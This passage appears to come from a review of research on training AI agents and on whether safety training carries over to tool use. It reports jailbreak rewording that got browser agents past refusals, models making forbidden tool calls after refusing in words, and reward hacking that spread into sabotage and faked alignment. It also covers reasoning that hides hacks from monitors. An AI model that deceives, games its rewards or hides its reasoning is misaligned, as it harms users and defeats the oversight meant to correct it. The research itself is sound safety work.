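Extra text can still help agents. *CodeScout* (2026) added context to the problem descriptions given to three models in three scaffolds. Success rates rose throughout, and the models that were weakest as agents gained the most.

### When prompts and training help each other

Optimizing the prompt and training the weights can work better together than either does alone. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's first author, alternated the two in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. Every six training steps, GEPA updated a set of four or eight prompts. Reinforcement learning then divided the attempts at each problem evenly among those prompts and compared them all as one group, so the model could learn from a correct answer even if only one prompt led to it.

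| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | With GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking difficult claims | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These scores are the levels where fitted curves flatten out, so they are partly extrapolated from the measured results. The combination also matched the best measured score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. It changed the weights less, probably because the prompts held some of the task-specific information, and the model remained better at learning a second task. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that prompt optimization alone typically cannot match the gains from training, a more modest claim than GEPA's.

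A prompt that works better right away can be less useful for training. In *P^2O* (2026), a model scored 24.4% on difficult problems with prompts from a stronger teacher model and 16.2% with prompts it wrote itself. But the teacher's prompts helped less in training. The paper's explanation is that a prompt helps in training only if the model can learn to behave the same way without it.

Other combinations of methods interfere with each other. In one setup in the *MAGE* experiments, a chain-of-thought prompt's score fell from 71.1% to 68.9% after an optimizer called MIPROv2 revised it. Reinforcement learning can also undo useful behavior learned through SFT. Murphy and Saenz applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned through SFT to gather information carefully. Its average reward rose because it asked fewer questions, but it performed worse on high-risk patients.

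## Does safety training carry over to agents? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Most of the safety training described so far shaped single replies. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, and Constitutional AI taught a model to object to harmful requests in conversation. An agent can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, such as by deleting the wrong files. Developers therefore add safeguards beyond training, and since 2024 researchers have tested how reliably models that learned to refuse harmful requests in chat still refuse them when given tools.

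### The case for layers

Suppose a user tells an agent that a disk is almost full and asks it to delete as many files as it can. Several safeguards could keep the agent from deleting the user's family photos. The prompt can include an instruction to ask before deleting anything. If the agent writes out its reasoning, a person or a program can read it and stop the deletion. A separate review can check the plan before the agent acts. Preference tuning can make the model less likely to propose a reckless plan.

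In 2023, Seth Herd argued in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* that agents built on language models are well suited to such layers because their goals, plans and reasoning are in readable text. Herd added a review step, in which the scaffold sends the plan to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the discussion behind it. The scaffold then asks that copy questions such as what the worst side effect could be. If the estimated danger is too high, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Developers might readily accept this safeguard because it also catches plans that would not work.

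Herd concedes several points to critics. The reviewer has the blind spots of any language model, and the written reasoning may not determine the model's answer. Developers will be tempted to relax a review that rejects too many plans. Layers can also weaken one another, because when preference tuning makes a model behave well, its developers have fewer everyday reasons to pay for the other safeguards. Herd presents the combination as the most practical option available but does not claim that it guarantees safety.

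The argument also depended on agents' models getting no further reinforcement learning. Herd noted that without it, nothing directly rewards a model for deceiving its reviewers, but developers now train their leading agents with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### Three checks and one blind spot

If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of harmful actions will get past all three. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

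Real safeguards probably lie between these extremes. Let s be the share of harmful actions that fool all three checks for a common reason, and q the chance that a check misses any other harmful action. Then

P(all three miss) = s + (1 − s) · q³

In the table, q is set so that each check still misses 10% overall.

| Harmful actions in the shared blind spot (s) | Missed by each check | Missed by all three |
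|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all three checks share a blind spot that covers 1% of harmful actions, together they miss about eleven times as many harmful actions as they would without it. If the blind spot covers 5%, adding a fourth check that shares it would barely help.

The steps in an agent are likely to share blind spots because one model often interprets the rules in the prompt, writes the reasoning and, in a second call, reviews the plan. If the model does not know that a folder holds the only copy of the photos, none of these steps will reveal it. A fresh copy of the model may still catch some mistakes, since models in the earlier self-correction experiments rejected errors more readily when the errors were not in their own reasoning. Herd also suggests using different models as reviewers, which should reduce the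 shared blind spots further.

Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training. They found that RLHF might fail under five of these conditions. Its variant with AI feedback might fail under the same five and a sixth, collusion between the model and its AI judge. Using both kinds of feedback therefore adds little protection. They call their analysis exploratory, and it omits monitoring, so it does not cover the full mixture that Herd proposed.

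### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI has tried to join two of these layers by training models to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules into its prompt and collect its chains of thought and answers to sensitive requests. A reward model that can read the rules filters these examples.
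3. They delete the rules from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on what remains. The model thus learns to recall the rules and apply them in its reasoning.
4. They apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

RLHF and Constitutional AI also depend on rules, but they use them only to produce labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. In deliberative alignment, the text of the rules enters the training data through the chains of thought. The method needs no human-written answers, but the same reward model filters the SFT data and supplies the reward. If that model misapplies a rule, the error can affect both training stages.

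In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for advice on hiding payments from the police. The model decodes it, identifies the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting such attempts and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. But o1 was also much better at reasoning in general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching it the rules.

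Other researchers soon built similar datasets, such as SafeChain and STAR-1, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as pairing harmful requests with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. The survey also cites a finding that simple reasoning can give comparable safety, which suggests that long deliberation may not be essential. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies training in which a strong reasoning model (the teacher) writes the examples for a weaker one (the student). Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but the study traces some of the student's remaining unsafe behavior to its base model.

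These tests mostly concern chat. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, applied the method to agents in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught o3 rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief itself made covert actions less common, so the improvement could be smaller in real use.

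### Refusing in words, acting with tools

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that models refuse harmful requests less often as browser agents than in chat. They wrote 100 harmful browser tasks and a matching chat request for each. For example, a chat request might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal a social security number, while the browser task asks the agent to write that email to a named person in a mail program. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. For o1-preview, the figures were 4% and 13%. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the o1-preview agent attempted 63.

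The length of the web page text did not explain the difference, since GPT-4o did not become more compliant when the researchers placed about 25,000 tokens of page content before an ordinary chat request. The agent's role or the form of the request seems to have mattered more. *SafeArena* (2025), another test of web agents, also found low refusal rates and concluded that safety training transferred poorly to web tasks.

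Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer more directly on five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave the models each of 384 harmful requests twice, once in plain chat and once with tools for work in finance, healthcare, education or law. A program then checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as changing a grade without approval. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

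| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call where chat did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals carried over only partly. If they had carried over perfectly, the third column would contain only zeros. Every model was safer on requests it had refused in chat, but a refusal roughly halved the risk for Llama and made little difference for Qwen. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools in the request, so their wording differed from the chat versions.

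The models' internal activity provides a partial explanation. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average activity on harmless chat requests from the average on harmful ones to find a direction associated with refusal. When the models had tools, activity along this direction fell in four of the five models, and low activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring activity to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call rather than a safer one.

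### What a safety prompt and an outside check add

Newer and larger models had the same weakness in February 2026. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models on requests for restricted data. Most of the requests were written to get around refusals. Only the end of the system prompt varied. One version told the model to verify that each action was authorized, and another encouraged it to call tools freely. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden tool call.

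| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A few sentences in the prompt made a large difference to models that already had safety training, but even GPT-5.2 still made forbidden calls in more than a quarter of runs with the safety prompt. Gupta and colleagues found similar variation between models. A safety prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after chat refusals from 25% to 3%, but Mistral's only from 25% to 23%. DeepSeek's odd result in the last column occurred because the model made fewer calls of every kind when encouraged to make more.

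Much of Claude's lead also came from not using tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe. Counting only those runs is somewhat unfair to Claude, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request.

Models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message in each run, so in some of these cases the model may have looked up the records and then declined to reveal them. That would be less serious than revealing them, but someone who read only the final message would not know that the agent had opened the records.

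The study also tested a program, separate from the model, that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but with the neutral prompt, the share of runs that leaked personal data into the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. A fixed program has gaps, but a request that misleads the model cannot change the program's rules.

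One of Claude's failures shows how layers can interfere with each other. In its reasoning, the model recognized a manipulation attempt and resolved to follow security practice. It then requested four sets of production credentials, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The outside program blocked the requests in that run, but they would have succeeded without it. By a rough keyword analysis, Claude noted the risk and acted anyway in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them.

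### Safety training on agent tasks

Many risky requests also call for care rather than refusal. The full disk example comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that all 19 open models tested did badly on safety on ToolEmu, although their developers had given them safety training. The models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

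Plaut then used DPO to train four of the models on pairs of complete agent runs, preferring the safer run in each pair. This made the agents much safer. Plaut next trained them to be more helpful, expecting the safety gains to disappear, and measured how much remained:

Persistence = ( Safety(S, H) − Safety(H) ) / ( Safety(S) − Safety(H) )

Plaut found that, on average, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after helpfulness training. For example, if an agent scored 1.0 after helpfulness training alone (H) and 2.0 after safety training alone (S), a score of 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training (S, H) would mean that 84% of the gain had persisted.

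However, with every training method, agents that became safer also became proportionally less helpful. Training for both goals at once only moved agents along this same trade-off, even though the data contained runs that were both safe and helpful. In those runs, the agent typically gathered information and then offered the user clear options before changing anything.

Training on plain-text refusals can also reduce harmful tool use in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that such training, which included no tool calls, reduced harmful tool use by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same method did not work cleanly on every model, so developers have to test whether refusal training has changed what an agent does.

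### Misbehavior that survived RLHF

In these experiments, agents receive a risky or harmful request, but Anthropic showed in November 2025 that an agent could learn to misbehave without one. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by making tests report success on code that does not work.

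The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train real models and that were known to be open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained or rewarded. It cooperated with users who had malicious aims, and it pretended to share its developers' goals while reasoning about others. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior.

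The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that RLHF had solved the problem. This result is more troubling than a weak refusal because the training made the fault harder to find.

Three remedies worked:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that did not learn to exploit its reward did not develop the wider misbehavior.
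- **More varied safety training.** RLHF was more effective when its prompts went beyond chat and included situations closer to the agent tasks.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During reinforcement learning, the prompt told the model that exploiting the reward was acceptable. The model still cheated, but this change reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%.

The usual explanation for the last remedy is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions also learns to break rules in general. If the prompt permits the cheating, the same training does not teach the model to break rules.

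*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the main effect in an open training environment, where cheating led to broad misbehavior and inoculation prompting prevented it. The study also tested giving the model the same permission before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model came to endorse this view when asked, even under pressure, but it still misbehaved broadly after reinforcement learning, so its statements were again a poor guide to its actions.

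The original experiment made cheating more likely than normal, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable environments. It therefore shows what can happen in a realistic training process but is weak evidence of how often it does. The remedies may also be less complete than they appear. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide such misbehavior so that it appears only in certain contexts. Chat-only RLHF had a similar effect in Anthropic's study.

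### Can people still rely on the chain of thought?

An agent's reasoning may reveal more about it than its chat behavior does, provided the reasoning mentions what influenced the agent. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions, such as a note that a professor favored one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In many tests the rate was below 20%, the figure that Cartagena and Teixeira cite. Reinforcement learning on answers raised these rates at first, but they soon leveled off.

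A model needs very little reasoning to use a hint, so it can easily leave the hint out of its chain of thought. A complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing down the steps, which is a main argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from competing developers worked on the paper together, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. It recommends monitoring chains of thought alongside other safeguards, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

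Training can damage this safeguard in several ways. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the paper's lead author says that long reinforcement learning may move the reasoning away from ordinary English, and that some models already use words in peculiar ways. Rewarding reasoning for looking good is a more direct danger. Earlier work at OpenAI suggested that if a monitor's verdict on the reasoning is part of the reward, the reasoning becomes less useful to the monitor.

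Google measured this effect in a small training run, separate from its production models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When training applied pressure to the model's thoughts, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the reward could not depend on the thoughts, the share of unmentioned hacks stayed about the same.

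Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a reward that doesn't match what developers want can also make reasoning less informative. It lists other possible causes, including accidental leaks of the reasoning into grading and models that reason internally instead of in text.

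The outlook for monitoring models' reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI described this reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. OpenAI acknowledges that neither measure is perfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow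 more intelligent.

This fits the usual explanation of why chain of thought helps, since a model that can compute more before each token needs fewer written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, consistently do more without written reasoning after fine-tuning. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation per token. If this is right, ordinary progress in pretraining weakens the safeguard even when developers handle reinforcement learning carefully.

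Developers may be able to train some of the lost information back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage after other training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output. The quantity is the mutual information

I(C; Y | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, C)

where x is the prompt, C the chain of thought and Y the output. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, so the formula measures how much uncertainty about the output disappears when someone reads the reasoning. Suppose an agent either deletes a file or asks first, each half the time. If its reasoning always reveals which, the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning reads the same in both cases, it is zero.

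The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning they had made less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been altered. These tests do not show whether the method would work on a model that can complete most of a task without writing out its reasoning.
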